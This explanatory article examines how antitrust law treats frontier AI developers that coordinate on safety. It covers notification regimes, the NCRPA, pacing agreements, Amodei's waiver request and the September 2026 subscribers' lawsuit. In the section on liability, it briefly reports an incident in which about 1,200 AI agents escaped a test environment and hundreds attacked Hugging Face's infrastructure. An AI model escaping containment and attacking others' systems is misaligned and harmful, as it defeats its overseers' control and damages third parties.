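# Government authorisation of industry bodies and coordinated AI safety work

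## What it means for government to authorise an industry body

Government authorisation of an industry body is a public authority's decision to allow an association of firms to exist, or to allow its members to do a specified thing together. Governments have made such decisions about trade associations, research consortia, professional societies and stock exchanges. In the 2020s the issue also arose for the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems, usually called frontier developers. Competitors would have to cooperate on some of the work that might make these systems safer, such as warning one another of an attack or agreeing on how to test a model before release.

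The argument for letting AI laboratories coordinate on safety is that commercial pressure leads them to sacrifice it for the next product, which Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, describes as a race to the bottom. The argument for caution is that rivals could use such coordination to agree not to compete, which competition law (antitrust law, in American usage) exists to prevent. One contributor to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), a survey of antitrust specialists, recalled a long history of industry collaborations that set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Government approval might separate honest cooperation from anticompetitive agreements, but it might also add delay or lend official cover to a cartel.

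A state may require approval before an industry body forms, in which case the founders apply to a ministry and have no lawful association until it agrees. Or it may let the body form freely but require approval before members exchange certain information, pool resources or adopt a common rule. The Frontier Model Forum, the safety association of the large US developers, formed freely when Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced it, as Microsoft did on its policy blog. But if the same companies agreed to delay their next models, the agreement would fall under the law that governs price cartels.

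Firms also apply for approval for different reasons. Some have to, because acting without approval is unlawful even if the activity is harmless. Others do not need approval but apply because a favourable answer lowers the chance of a prosecution or a lawsuit. People call both "permission", which causes much confusion. CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal* quotes Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, who wrote in September 2026 that the US government should "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". He was asking for protection from legal action, whereas the founders of an industry association in China need permission for it to exist and must register it with the civil affairs authorities.

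### A scale of regimes

Six arrangements cover most of the ground, in rising order of how much officials or legislators settle in advance.

| Regime | What firms must do first | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Free association, enforcement afterwards | Nothing; agencies and courts pursue unlawful conduct when they find it | The Frontier Model Forum |
| Notification | Tell the authority, without waiting for consent | A US research venture that files under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act |
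| Optional clearance | Nothing by law, though they may ask for an official opinion | A business review letter from the US Department of Justice |
| Statutory exemption | Stay within the terms of the statute | The US exemption of 2015 for exchanging cyber threat indicators |
| Mandatory approval | Obtain consent before forming the body or acting together | Registration of industry associations in China |
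| Licensed body with public duties | Obtain recognition, then perform duties under supervision | The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which polices US stockbrokers under the Securities and Exchange Commission |

Protection for the firms does not increase steadily from row to row. A statutory exemption protects them better than any letter, even though no official has to review the particular case. In the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, whose text Felstead reproduces, Congress exempted a whole class of conduct at once, providing that private entities would not violate any antitrust law by exchanging cyber threat indicators or defensive measures for cybersecurity purposes. In a business review letter, by contrast, the Department of Justice (DOJ) addresses a single proposal and states how it may respond if the firms go ahead.

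A safe harbour is similar to such a letter, but any firm can use it. The authority publishes conditions, and firms that meet them can expect no challenge. The DOJ and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which both enforce US antitrust law, issued guidelines in 2000 containing "safety zones" of this type. One zone covered collaborations whose members together held no more than 20 per cent of the market. Another covered joint research if at least three other independent research efforts could take its place. Felstead doubts that either threshold would have helped frontier laboratories, which seems plausible because the industry has so few leading firms. The agencies withdrew the guidelines in December 2024. They were still working on an update in July 2026, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026).

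Guidance governs only how the agency that issues it uses its discretion, as Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* explains. Judges in private or state cases may find it persuasive but need not follow it. An agency also cannot create a new statutory exemption by interpretation. A company that asks for "clearance" and receives guidance therefore has only a statement of how one enforcer intends to act, which a later administration may revise.

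### What the Sherman Act forbids

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 is the central provision of US antitrust law for any industry body. It outlaws every contract, combination or conspiracy in restraint of trade. Read literally, it would cover almost any commercial contract, so the courts have long applied it only to *unreasonable* restraints.

The offence requires an agreement, and a developer that pauses its own work independently, whatever its reason, has not made one. Courts have also refused to treat parallel behaviour alone as a conspiracy when a few rivals are watching one another. In September 2026, subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Elon Musk's SpaceXAI and Google, alleging that the four had agreed to slow their AI development. Huamani (2026) reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* that the plaintiffs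 objected to the companies slowing down together, but not to each company doing so on its own.

Once a court finds an agreement, it chooses between two main tests. Under the *per se* rule, it condemns the agreement without examining its justification or actual effects. The rule applies to conduct so regularly harmful that a full inquiry would waste time: fixing prices, dividing markets, rigging bids and, in the usual statement of the doctrine, restricting output. Lawyers call such agreements "naked" restraints because no wider joint project accompanies them. Under the *rule of reason*, which governs most cases, the court weighs competitive harm against competitive benefit. According to the FTC's guide for businesses, this inquiry covers the kind of agreement, the harm it might do, and whether the firms reasonably need it to obtain the "procompetitive benefits" they claim.

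Safety benefits may not count as "procompetitive". In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court considered an engineers' society that forbade its members to bid against one another on price. The society argued that cheap engineering endangers the public, but the Court rejected the defence that competition itself was the danger. A contributor to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce survey concluded from this case that the law arguably bars agencies and courts from weighing other kinds of benefit, including public safety, against a loss of competition. If that reading is right, developers could defend a joint testing programme by arguing that it produces better and more trustworthy products, but they could not defend a joint slowdown by arguing that the race is too dangerous.

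The DOJ and the FTC can both enforce these rules through civil cases. Only the DOJ can bring criminal cases, which an archived DOJ manual reserves for naked restraints, with fines of up to $100 million. State attorneys general can sue under federal law on behalf of their residents, or under their own states' antitrust statutes. Private parties can also sue, and the Clayton Act, as the FTC summarises it, entitles them to triple damages and a court order against the practice. Under this rule, known as trebling, customers who prove a loss of $100 million recover $300 million, plus the costs of the suit.

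Private plaintiffs bring most US antitrust cases, which limits the protection a friendly regulator can offer. The subscribers' suit shows how quickly they can act. Amodei published an essay on 12 September 2026 calling for developers to slow down together, and executives of the rival companies publicly endorsed it. Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026) dates the complaint to 18 September, six days after the essay. The plaintiffs have so far only alleged an agreement, but they needed no agency's consent to sue, and a business review letter to the defendants would not have stopped them.

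European law forbids much the same conduct, but its text also sets out when that conduct is justified. Article 101(1) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements between firms, and decisions by their associations, that may affect trade between member states and have the object or effect of restricting competition. Article 101(3) lifts the prohibition where an agreement improves production or distribution or promotes technical or economic progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, imposes only indispensable restrictions and does not eliminate competition. Until 2004, firms had to notify the European Commission to obtain this exemption. Now they judge for themselves whether they meet the conditions, and bear the consequences if they are wrong.

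### Four kinds of safety work

Felstead lists seven ways frontier laboratories could collaborate, from pooling computing power to coordinating pauses. For legal purposes, these fall into four kinds, each carrying more risk than the one before.

**Threat and incident information** carries the least antitrust risk. It includes warnings about malicious users, newly found weaknesses in models, and reports of accidents and near misses. A 2014 DOJ and FTC policy statement on cybersecurity is a close precedent. It explained that properly designed sharing of technical threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. According to Mondaq, the statement dealt with threat signatures and defensive measures, not prices, output, customers, costs or strategic plans. AI developers can usually share threat information without revealing such commercial details, but a laboratory with access to a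 rival's unreleased model may be able to infer commercially sensitive facts from it.

**Joint testing and research** involves closer cooperation between rivals. They might attack each other's models to find faults (cross red-teaming), share computers for safety experiments, or build a model together to use as a test instrument. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own safety evaluations on the other's publicly available models. Felstead thinks most work of this kind would likely survive a rule-of-reason inquiry. Laboratories that combine assets and see one another's methods may still compete less hard in research, and this concern would be greater for unreleased models than for the public ones tested in 2025.

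**Common standards** are rules about how developers should test, document or safeguard their models. The FTC accepts that professional associations may adopt reasonable ethical codes to protect the public, and expects most such codes to help competition. It has acted against codes that restrict how members compete, as when an organisation of store planners tried to stop its members from offering free or discounted design services. It has also acted against associations that have a strong market position and withhold something outsiders need. Estate agents' boards in the United States, for example, kept certain brokers out of listing services that they could hardly sell a house without. The AI counterpart would be a safety certificate that large customers insist on and that only the founding companies can realistically earn.

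**Pacing agreements**, by which developers slow, cap or pause the development or release of more capable models, are the riskiest. The law firm Holland & Knight notes that a court could characterise such an agreement as an output restriction, a limit that competitors place on the quantity, quality or pace of what they produce. A safety motive would then be unlikely to protect it. The firm contrasts this with an agreement to invest jointly in safety research while each company keeps its own timetable. A judge would view that agreement very differently, even if the same concerns motivated it.

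How much depends on the form of the arrangement can be seen from one proposal. In *Coordinated pausing* (2023), Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett suggested that when a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer should stop work on it and other developers should stop work on similar models. They described four versions, and Felstead assesses the antitrust exposure of each:

- Developers pause voluntarily, with only public pressure to move them. There is no agreement, and so little risk.
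- Developers sign a contract to pause. This runs a considerable risk of *per se* condemnation, because the parties agree to curtail research and supply.
- Each developer contracts separately with the same auditor, who tells all of them to stop when one model fails. One firm's failure still suppresses another firm's output. But the independence of the auditor and the objectivity of the tests would give the developers a colourable argument for the rule of reason.
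- A statute or regulation requires the pause. Firms that obey it do not violate antitrust law.

The models stop in every version, but the legal exposure ranges from almost none to possible prosecution, depending on who made the decision. Authorisation attracts developers who want to slow down together because it gives them a way to move a pause from the second version some distance towards the fourth.

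A court might not apply the *per se* rule to a safety pause. Felstead points to *NCAA v. Board of Regents*, a case about televised college football, in which the Supreme Court declined to apply the rule because a sports league cannot offer its product unless competitors agree on some restraints. Judges may also decline to apply the rule to a type of arrangement they have little experience with, and developers could reasonably argue that AI safety agreements are new. The football analogy would be a weaker argument for them, because rival laboratories can produce models without agreeing on anything.

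The line between standards and pacing is also blurred. Amodei's September essay proposed capability checkpoints, under which a model that shows a specified dangerous ability would have to pass specified safety certifications before its developer could take it further. These checkpoints are formally a technical standard, but if certification took a year, they would also be an agreement to delay the model's further development by that long.

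### The National Cooperative Research and Production Act

The United States already has a law for rivals who want to do research together. The U.S. Congress' *National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993* (1993) began in 1984 as a measure for joint research. Congress extended it to joint production in 1993 and to standards bodies in 2004. It works by notification, in this order:

1. Two or more firms sign a written agreement for one of the purposes on the Act's list. These include experiment and systematic study, the testing of basic engineering techniques, the experimental production and testing of models and prototypes, and the collection, exchange and analysis of research information. If anyone later brings an antitrust claim over the venture, the court must apply the rule of reason. This protection is automatic and needs no filing.
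2. Within 90 days of signing, a party to the venture may notify the Attorney General and the FTC at the same time. The notification names the members and describes the nature and objectives of the venture.
3. Within 30 days, one of the agencies publishes a short notice in the *Federal Register*, the government's official journal. The parties see the text first. They can withdraw their filing until the notice appears, but they then lose the protection that filing brings.
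4. From the date of publication, or from the end of the 30 days if the agencies publish nothing, a successful claimant can recover only its actual loss, with interest and legal costs. The limit covers private claims, claims by states and claims under state antitrust laws, provided that the conduct lies within what the venture disclosed.
5. When the membership changes, the venture has another 90 days to report the change if it wants to keep the limit on damages.

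In the earlier example, the customers who lost $100 million would recover $100 million plus interest and costs, instead of $300 million plus costs. The Act also discourages weak claims by letting a defendant that substantially prevails recover its legal costs from a claimant who sued frivolously, unreasonably or in bad faith.

No official decides at any stage whether the venture is desirable. The U.S. Department of Justice's model notice records only that the venture has filed, and that it did so to limit the damages that antitrust plaintiffs could recover. The agencies' handling of the filing is not admissible in court to support either side of an antitrust claim. The firms receive their protection even if the agencies do nothing, whereas under a licensing system an unanswered application leaves the applicant without a licence. Filing also takes little work. According to the Department's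 *Filing a Notification Under the NCRPA*, a research venture sends a letter, a draft of the notice and the name of someone who can approve the final wording, and everything except the published notice stays confidential.

The Act does not give joint ventures immunity. A court that weighs a venture under the rule of reason may still find it unlawful and order it to stop. Felstead points out that the rule-of-reason guarantee may not cover laboratories that cooperate informally, because it extends to persons "making or performing a contract" to carry out a joint venture. Congress also excluded some activities from the definition of a joint venture, including dividing markets and exchanging information on costs, prices or marketing that the venture does not reasonably require.

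Two of the exclusions affect pacing. One covers any agreement that restricts the production of a product, process or service other than the venture's own. Another covers any agreement that restricts a member's participation in other research and development, except as needed to prevent misappropriation of the venture's results or members' contributions. A mutual promise by developers not to train models above a certain size would, on the face of the text, fall under one or both. The developers would then face the ordinary law, under which a court could apply the *per se* rule and award plaintiffs trebled damages, though exclusion would not in itself make the promise illegal. Felstead proposes an amendment to admit pauses that respond to a defined safety trigger and follow a transparent, time-limited and reviewable procedure.

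The law protects standard-setting more than pacing, but it mainly protects the organisation that writes the standards. To qualify, a body must develop voluntary consensus standards through procedures that provide openness, a balance of interests, due process, appeals and consensus. An invitation-only group of frontier developers would have trouble qualifying, though it could still file as a research venture. The definition of a standards body also excludes its participants. If a court finds that a standard violated antitrust law, an organisation that filed notice pays single damages, but a company that sent engineers to the drafting committee and stood to profit from the standard is still exposed to triple damages.

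### The question in its exact form

The Act thus gives the most protection to joint testing and research, which would probably survive a lawsuit without it, and none to the agreements that carry the greatest legal risk. Whether authorisation helps or hinders coordination between AI developers may therefore differ by type of safety work, and it also depends on what authorisation is compared with. An official letter approving the exchange of incident reports helps if company lawyers would otherwise have blocked the exchange, but only delays it if they would have allowed it. A mandatory licence for the same exchange would be a burden compared with free association, while a pacing agreement that a court would otherwise strike down may need some act of the state to be lawful. The evidence therefore has to be examined separately for each kind of safety work and against a specific alternative.

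## The case for seeking government approval before rivals coordinate on safety

The case for seeking government approval before coordinating begins with the race between developers. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) bases this case on *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019), which describes the race to the bottom on safety as a collective action problem. All developers would be better off if they all cooperated, but each believes that it gains by defecting. A company that spends three more months testing a model bears the whole cost of the delay, and its rivals can use those months to win its customers.

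The argument then runs as follows:

1. Racing developers take less care than they would choose jointly, and none of them can put this right by slowing down alone.
2. An agreement to slow down together would work only if it were credible, which takes firm commitments, a way to check compliance and a penalty for cheating.
3. A court that saw those features in an agreement between competitors might well take it for a cartel.
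4. The companies cannot remove that legal risk by drafting the agreement more carefully, so a government has to remove it for them.

### Why one developer hesitates to slow down alone

In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with catastrophic risks from technology, published an open letter asking every laboratory to pause its training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no laboratory paused. Felstead argues that this was because none of them could be confident the others would follow. That may be right, or the laboratories may simply have thought a pause unnecessary.

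By 2026 at least one of them had moved closer to the letter's view. In an essay that Felstead (2026) discusses in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, Anthropic wrote that it would expect to slow or temporarily pause its frontier work if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. Stopping alone, it wrote, "would change who the front-runner is" and little else. Felstead also quotes a former OpenAI safety researcher, who said that even if one laboratory wants to act responsibly, "others can still cut corners to catch up", which pushes all of them to go faster.

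Anthropic has since slowed down somewhat on its own. According to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), it moved the start of pre-training for its next model from November 2026 to January 2027 to improve security and alignment, and it will wait longer if the improvements fall short. It kept small-scale internal research going in the meantime. This delay is a much smaller step than the verified stop described in Anthropic's essay, but it suggests that competition limits how long a developer will wait rather than preventing any delay.

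### Why a credible agreement resembles a cartel

Price cartels also face a collective action problem, because each member can gain by secretly undercutting the others. A cartel therefore lasts only if its members can detect and punish cheating. Developers who want a pause to last need similar ways to detect and punish violations. Anthropic's conditions for a pause include that several well-resourced laboratories in several countries all stop under the same conditions, and that each can verify that the others have stopped. The parties would also have to agree on what triggers the pause, what ends it and who decides disputes.

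According to Felstead, the central difficulty is that commitments, duties to notify, verification and consequences for defection might make a pause work, but a plaintiff would also use them to prove that an agreement existed and what its terms were. Lawyers usually reduce antitrust risk by making an arrangement looser, but developers have less reason to trust a looser pause.

Felstead describes, for example, the coordinated pausing scheme of Alaga and Schuett, which would require developers to pause and notify other developers whenever a model failed its test. Developers would also withhold related research, investigate the dangerous capability and take precautions, and would resume only when they met set safety thresholds.

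When developers coordinate without government involvement, the versions likely to achieve more tend to carry more legal risk. The voluntary pause is the safest legally but, on Anthropic's reasoning, would achieve little, while the contract that gives each developer a promise to rely on carries the most risk. Felstead suggests that lawyers might explore whether a common auditor could count as a standard-setting body, which would ensure that the auditor's own conduct is judged under the rule of reason.

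A promise in OpenAI's charter shows how a small change in conduct can raise a competition law problem. OpenAI promises to "stop competing with and start assisting" another project that shares its values and comes close to artificial general intelligence first. Felstead reasons that if OpenAI merely stopped competing, it would be acting alone, so there would be no agreement to challenge. To assist the other project, however, it would presumably need that project's consent, and the charter anticipates case-by-case agreements, which might restrict output. OpenAI has left the trigger so vague that the promise may never take effect, which is perhaps why nobody has had to test it.

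*National Society of Professional Engineers* is the main reason to doubt that developers could defend an agreement in court by proving that it made the world safer. The engineers appealed to public safety, much as a developer might when describing the AI race, and the Supreme Court called their argument "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". In the Court's view, Congress had already decided that competition produces better results, and an industry could not reopen that decision by showing that its work was hazardous.

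Felstead allows that frontier AI may be different in kind, because the possible harm is catastrophic and diffuse and would fall largely on people who never bought anything from the companies. A court might therefore view a monitored pause triggered by a failed test more favourably. But people who use a badly designed bridge have not usually hired the engineer either, and the engineers still lost their case. AI differs mainly in scale. The form of the restraint may distinguish the cases better, since the society banned competitive bidding on every job, whereas a test-triggered pause would apply only to models with a demonstrated danger. Even so, no general counsel could be sure that a judge would accept this distinction.

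### What Amodei asked the government for

In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei proposed slowing frontier development without halting it. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* divides the proposal into three steps, only one of which directly raises the antitrust problem.

The plan starts with embedded evaluators. Staff from outside organisations such as METR, which tests frontier models, would work inside each company with nearly as much access as employees. They would check that the company follows its safety procedures, report incidents as they happen and give their own assessment of its models. Amodei compared them to the federal supervisors who work inside large American banks. Anthropic committed to this step immediately and needed no approval, because a company can let evaluators in without making an agreement with a rival.

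Next, developers in democratic countries would coordinate on common safety standards and limits on development. Besides the capability checkpoints described earlier, they might limit the computing power used for training, how training runs are structured, or the use of AI systems to improve other AI systems. Amodei wrote that some of the coordination that would matter most for pacing is "legally challenging, and will require government support". In a footnote he specified "government mediation or waivers of antitrust restrictions".

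Finally, democratic countries would seek an understanding with other governments, including China's, verified by inspections. Il Foglio's *The vices and virtues of the AI giants* (2026) describes the aim of the talks with Beijing as a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better ones. It also distinguishes the embedded evaluators, which bind only the company that adopts them, from the other two steps, which would also bind its competitors.

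Amodei's wording leaves open how much the government would have to do. He wrote that for antitrust reasons it would help if the US government could "mediate or at least enable these discussions", a sentence that Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) quotes against him. An official mediating the talks might keep them away from prices and customers, but the official's presence would not make an unlawful agreement lawful. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil Co.* (1940), the Supreme Court held that oil companies gained no immunity even if government employees knew of their price-fixing programmes and tacitly approved them.

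Only Congress could grant a waiver that stops customers and states from suing, and how much security it gave the companies would depend largely on its scope. The passage that CBS News quoted concerns "safety conversations", and *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026) likewise summarises the request as a waiver that would let rival laboratories discuss joint limits on pace. If a waiver covered only discussion, the companies could compare their concerns safely, but they could again be sued as soon as they adopted a limit. A waiver that also protected the limit would not be narrow in any ordinary sense.

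The subscribers' lawsuit of September 2026 gives some support to the case for seeking approval before talks begin. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, reports that the four plaintiffs built their complaint from the companies' public statements, including Amodei's statement that coordination on pace would need a waiver and the reply of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that his company would not wait for one. A court may well find that the statements fall short of an agreement, but Amodei's openness about the legal obstacle still gave the plaintiffs material for their case. Other executives will know this when they consider raising the subject in public.

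Amodei considers regulation of all US frontier companies, rather than an antitrust waiver, the most effective method of pacing. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* quotes his reason, which is that regulation "covers even those who are unwilling to cooperate voluntarily". A waiver removes the legal obstacle to an agreement, but any company can still refuse to join and is as tempted as before to overtake the others.

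His follow-up essay at the end of November moved further in this direction. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, wrote that the risk of losing control of a model depends partly on whether its developers are "willing (or required)" to hold it back when something looks wrong. Mynavi News lists the five principles he wants in legislation:

- Developers would have to assess risks when they begin training a new frontier model and when they begin using it internally, as well as before general release, and would have to disclose serious incidents.
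- Government bodies, or third parties licensed by government, would test and audit the models, and the authorities could block training, internal use or release under a defined procedure.
- Companies would have to admit independent evaluators with access close to that of employees.
- A developer would wait roughly 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next generation, and the responsible agency could extend the wait.
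- The authorities could stop the training or deployment of a model that did not meet the safety and security standards for its level of capability.

None of the five is an antitrust waiver. The waiting period would slow every covered developer by law, so none would need a promise from another. Amodei also wants companies that comply with the rules to remain liable under ordinary civil law if they cause harm through lack of care. In his later position, he is therefore asking for compulsory regulation, with much less of the legal protection that his critics objected to in September.

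### The official acts on offer

Felstead prefers legislation to guidance and discusses two statutes that Congress could adapt. One is the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, with the amendment for safety pauses described earlier. The other is the 2015 cybersecurity statute. He sees some merit in the argument that this statute already covers the sharing of relevant research between frontier laboratories, but he thinks it would be more prudent for Congress to add an express exemption for AI or pass a new law.

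The Law Reform Institute has drafted such a law, the "Collaboration on Frontier Model Risks Act", which Felstead reproduces in part. It would exempt companies that exchange "information or assistance relating to a frontier model risk" in order to prevent, investigate or mitigate that risk, and they would not have to apply for the exemption. The Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission could still ask a court to stop anticompetitive conduct that the exemption would otherwise protect. The court could order the companies to change their future conduct, but they would not owe damages for past conduct. "Assistance" might include joint testing, but reading it to include a mutual promise to stop training would be a stretch.

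In Congress, the best-known attempt is the carve-out associated with Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reported in September that senators had secured a narrow antitrust exemption for AI companies in the annual defence policy bill earlier in the year. The companies' interest in an exemption therefore predates Amodei's essay, though the essay made the subject far more contentious. The choice of bill was sensible, because Congress treats it as must-pass legislation and a small technical provision has a better chance there than by itself. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reported that AI legislation in general had largely stalled by the end of November, but expected the prospects to change when Democrats took control of both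 chambers in January 2027.

The Department of Justice and the FTC could act without waiting for Congress. By June 2026 they had opened a public inquiry into collaboration between competitors, and several submissions asked them to protect safety work by AI laboratories. Felstead wants any new guidelines to state when the agencies would analyse a pause under the rule of reason. He thinks companies could seek a business review letter for a particular project, but that this would be more onerous for them. He also rejects any general exemption from antitrust law, and would attach conditions to stop companies from using a safety mechanism as cover for ordinary collusion.

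### What protection is worth: an invented example

This invented example shows why a company might refuse a project that it expects to be lawful. Suppose a developer would gain $20 million from a joint safety project, after all costs except legal ones. If customers sued and won, they could prove losses of $2 billion. The company's lawyers put the chance of losing at 1 per cent. The expected cost is the amount the company would have to pay if it lost, multiplied by the chance of losing.

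| Legal position | Payable if the company loses | Chance of losing | Expected cost | Benefit minus expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection, trebled damages | $6 billion | 1% | $60 million | –$40 million |
| Damages limited to actual loss | $2 billion | 1% | $20 million | $0 |
| Approval, damages still trebled | $6 billion | 0.1% | $6 million | $14 million |

Without protection, the company stays out of the project, even though its lawyers think it has a 99% chance of winning a suit. If a statute limits claimants to their actual loss, the company breaks even, and the cost of defending the suit would probably lead it to decline. If approval cuts the chance of losing to a tenth of what it was, the project is worthwhile even if damages are still trebled. With both protections, the company's expected cost would fall to $2 million.

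A real company would probably be more cautious than this. Its directors may not be willing to treat a small chance of paying $6 billion like a $60 million bill. Felstead has the general counsel asking whether the company wants to spend years in litigation, with class actions following and state attorneys general not bound by a federal decision not to sue. Those costs arise even if the company wins. The sum also leaves out benefits to the public. Sparing the public $500 million of harm would be a good reason for society to want the project, but it would not change the company's calculation unless the company could capture some of the gain.

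The example explains why firms want protection, but it doesn't show that they should receive it. If a court correctly awards customers $2 billion in single damages, those customers have lost $2 billion. Approval removes a pointless deterrent if the 1 per cent chance represents judicial mistakes about harmless projects, but it leaves customers to bear the loss if that figure represents the chance that the project really does suppress competition. The company's exposure is the same in both cases, so to justify protection an official would need some way to tell harmless projects from harmful ones.

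### Where the argument is strong and where it is weak

The case for seeking approval depends on the chance of losing, which varies greatly between kinds of safety work. Suppose that for the same invented company, sharing threat information carries a 0.01 per cent chance of losing. The expected loss, after trebling, is then $600,000 against a benefit of $20 million, and an application for approval would hardly be worth the legal fees. The members of the Frontier Model Forum announced an information-sharing agreement in March 2025 without waiting for a new exemption. The remaining argument for seeking approval for such low-risk work is that uncertainty may deter companies from lawful cooperation, and this argument depends on evidence about how they behave.

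The figures are very different for a pacing agreement. If the chance of losing were 20 per cent, the expected cost would be $1.2 billion with trebling and $400 million without it. With trebling, the company would break even on a benefit of $20 million only if approval cut the chance of losing to about 0.33 per cent. A friendly letter from the Department of Justice could not plausibly do that, since any customer could still sue. Lighter forms of approval help least with pacing agreements, which most need an official act. A statute would suffice if it exempted the agreement or, as Felstead prefers, ordered developers to stop when a model crossed a specified threshold.

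Officials, legislators and smaller companies have disputed whether the leading developers need or deserve a waiver. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* reports their worry that it would strengthen the largest firms. Even if the argument for a waiver is sound, an American waiver has effect only under American law. A joint slowdown by US developers would also delay products for European customers, and the European Commission or a national competition authority could examine it under Article 101 whatever Washington had decided. Firms in Europe must assess their own agreements, and Constantin (2026), in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*, observes that Europe "has nobody to ask" for the equivalent of the waiver Amodei wants.

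Developers outside the United States would also remain free to continue. Anthropic did not pause alone because it expected the lead to pass to someone else, and a group of American companies with a waiver would face the same problem if capable developers elsewhere did not join them. The company warned that a slowdown which lets the least cautious developers catch up "could leave everyone less safe". Amodei proposes to address this in the global step of his plan, which Holland & Knight consider the most distant and speculative of the three steps. Until other governments take part, US approval can make a joint slowdown lawful only in the United States, and the companies will probably end it once they expect to lose their lead.

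## The case that no special permission is needed or deserved

Amodei's request for a waiver drew opposition within days, from people who agree on little else. Some think developers do not need a waiver, because genuine safety work is already lawful. Others think the largest developers do not deserve one, because they would use it to hold back smaller competitors. A critic can believe both, but the first claim needs evidence of what courts and enforcers would tolerate without a waiver, while the second needs evidence of how a waiver would change the market.

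### What existing law already allows

Jonathan Kanter, who headed the Justice Department's Antitrust Division under President Biden, said in remarks quoted by Mondaq that legitimate collaboration on safety and security requires no exemption "because the antitrust laws don't prohibit that kind of work". Stanley Woodward, the associate attorney general who was running the division in September 2026, also suggested that existing law could accommodate such work. He offered to meet any frontier laboratory with a concern. According to Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA*, he added that nobody had asked for a meeting, although industry leaders had been publicly calling for relief for several days.

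OpenAI took a similar position. Its chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, said the company had been working on safety with Anthropic and Google for several weeks, and The Indian Express reports that he saw no need for a waiver for those talks. He compared the work to airlines' cooperation on safety. The talks are some evidence that a large developer will discuss safety with rivals without official clearance. Lehane's opinion of the law is weaker evidence, because calling a waiver necessary would have cast doubt on talks his company was already holding.

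None of these statements is a promise not to sue. Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk* reports a senior US official as saying that enforcers needed to hear more about possible safety collaborations before deciding whether they were a problem. Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026) reports that in the spring Woodward's predecessor, the division's then acting head Omeed Assefi, was open to "creative solutions" but said that his staff were monitoring how AI companies shared information.

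The enforcers and the companies may also have had different conduct in mind. Woodward was alluding to the 2014 policy statement on sharing cybersecurity information. But Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies had approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown. Mondaq sharply distinguishes sharing cybersecurity information from coordinating a slowdown, because discussions of release timing, training investment and the pace of innovation come closer to decisions that competitors should make separately.

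Miller, an antitrust lawyer, argues that laboratories can do more safety work together than the waiver debate suggests, because several existing routes offer different degrees of protection and oversight. He may well be right about testing and about sharing threat information, such as warning rivals of an attack, but his argument does not help a company that wants its rivals to promise to stop training.

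### Can each company be careful on its own?

Kanter also denied that AI companies need to coordinate to deliver safe products. If he is right, the argument from the race between developers starts from a false premise. Lina Khan, who chaired the Federal Trade Commission under Biden, pointed to laws that already deal with "dangerous, unvetted or defective products". A company that expects to pay for the harm it causes has a reason to test its model properly, whatever its rivals do. The Townhall columnist prefers product liability to compulsory audits on similar grounds, since a company's liability grows with what its product does.

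Liability has limits, however. Holland & Knight describe an incident in July 2026 in which about 1,200 of OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test environment, and hundreds of them attacked the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Some 95 per cent of the agents were running an internal research model, so the danger arose before OpenAI had a finished product to sell. Hugging Face could sue for its losses, but laws about defective products would have given OpenAI little reason to test that model more slowly. Liability also doesn't deter a company from risking harm far beyond what it could ever pay for, and those who want a joint slowdown are worried about harm on that scale.

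The subscribers who sued the four developers also count on competition to produce responsible behaviour. In their complaint, Huamani reports, they accuse the companies of substituting "collective restraint for individual accountability". They also argue, according to CBS News, that competitors may not "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous". They cite, as an early sign of coordination, a July 2026 statement in which senior employees of several laboratories described "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. But the statement is also evidence from inside the companies that competition was discouraging the individual restraint the plaintiffs say they would accept.

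### Why many antitrust specialists prefer guidance to a statute

In November 2026 the U.S. Chamber of Commerce published antitrust specialists' answers on how the law should treat competing AI firms that agree to slow or coordinate the release of new capabilities. The Chamber had suggested two replies, that existing principles are enough or that an exemption or guidance is needed. The most common response combined parts of both, rejecting an exemption but saying that guidance from the agencies would be useful. The Chamber reported that "virtually no one" wanted a special exemption from Congress, but it gave no names or count, so it is unknown how many specialists gave the most common response.

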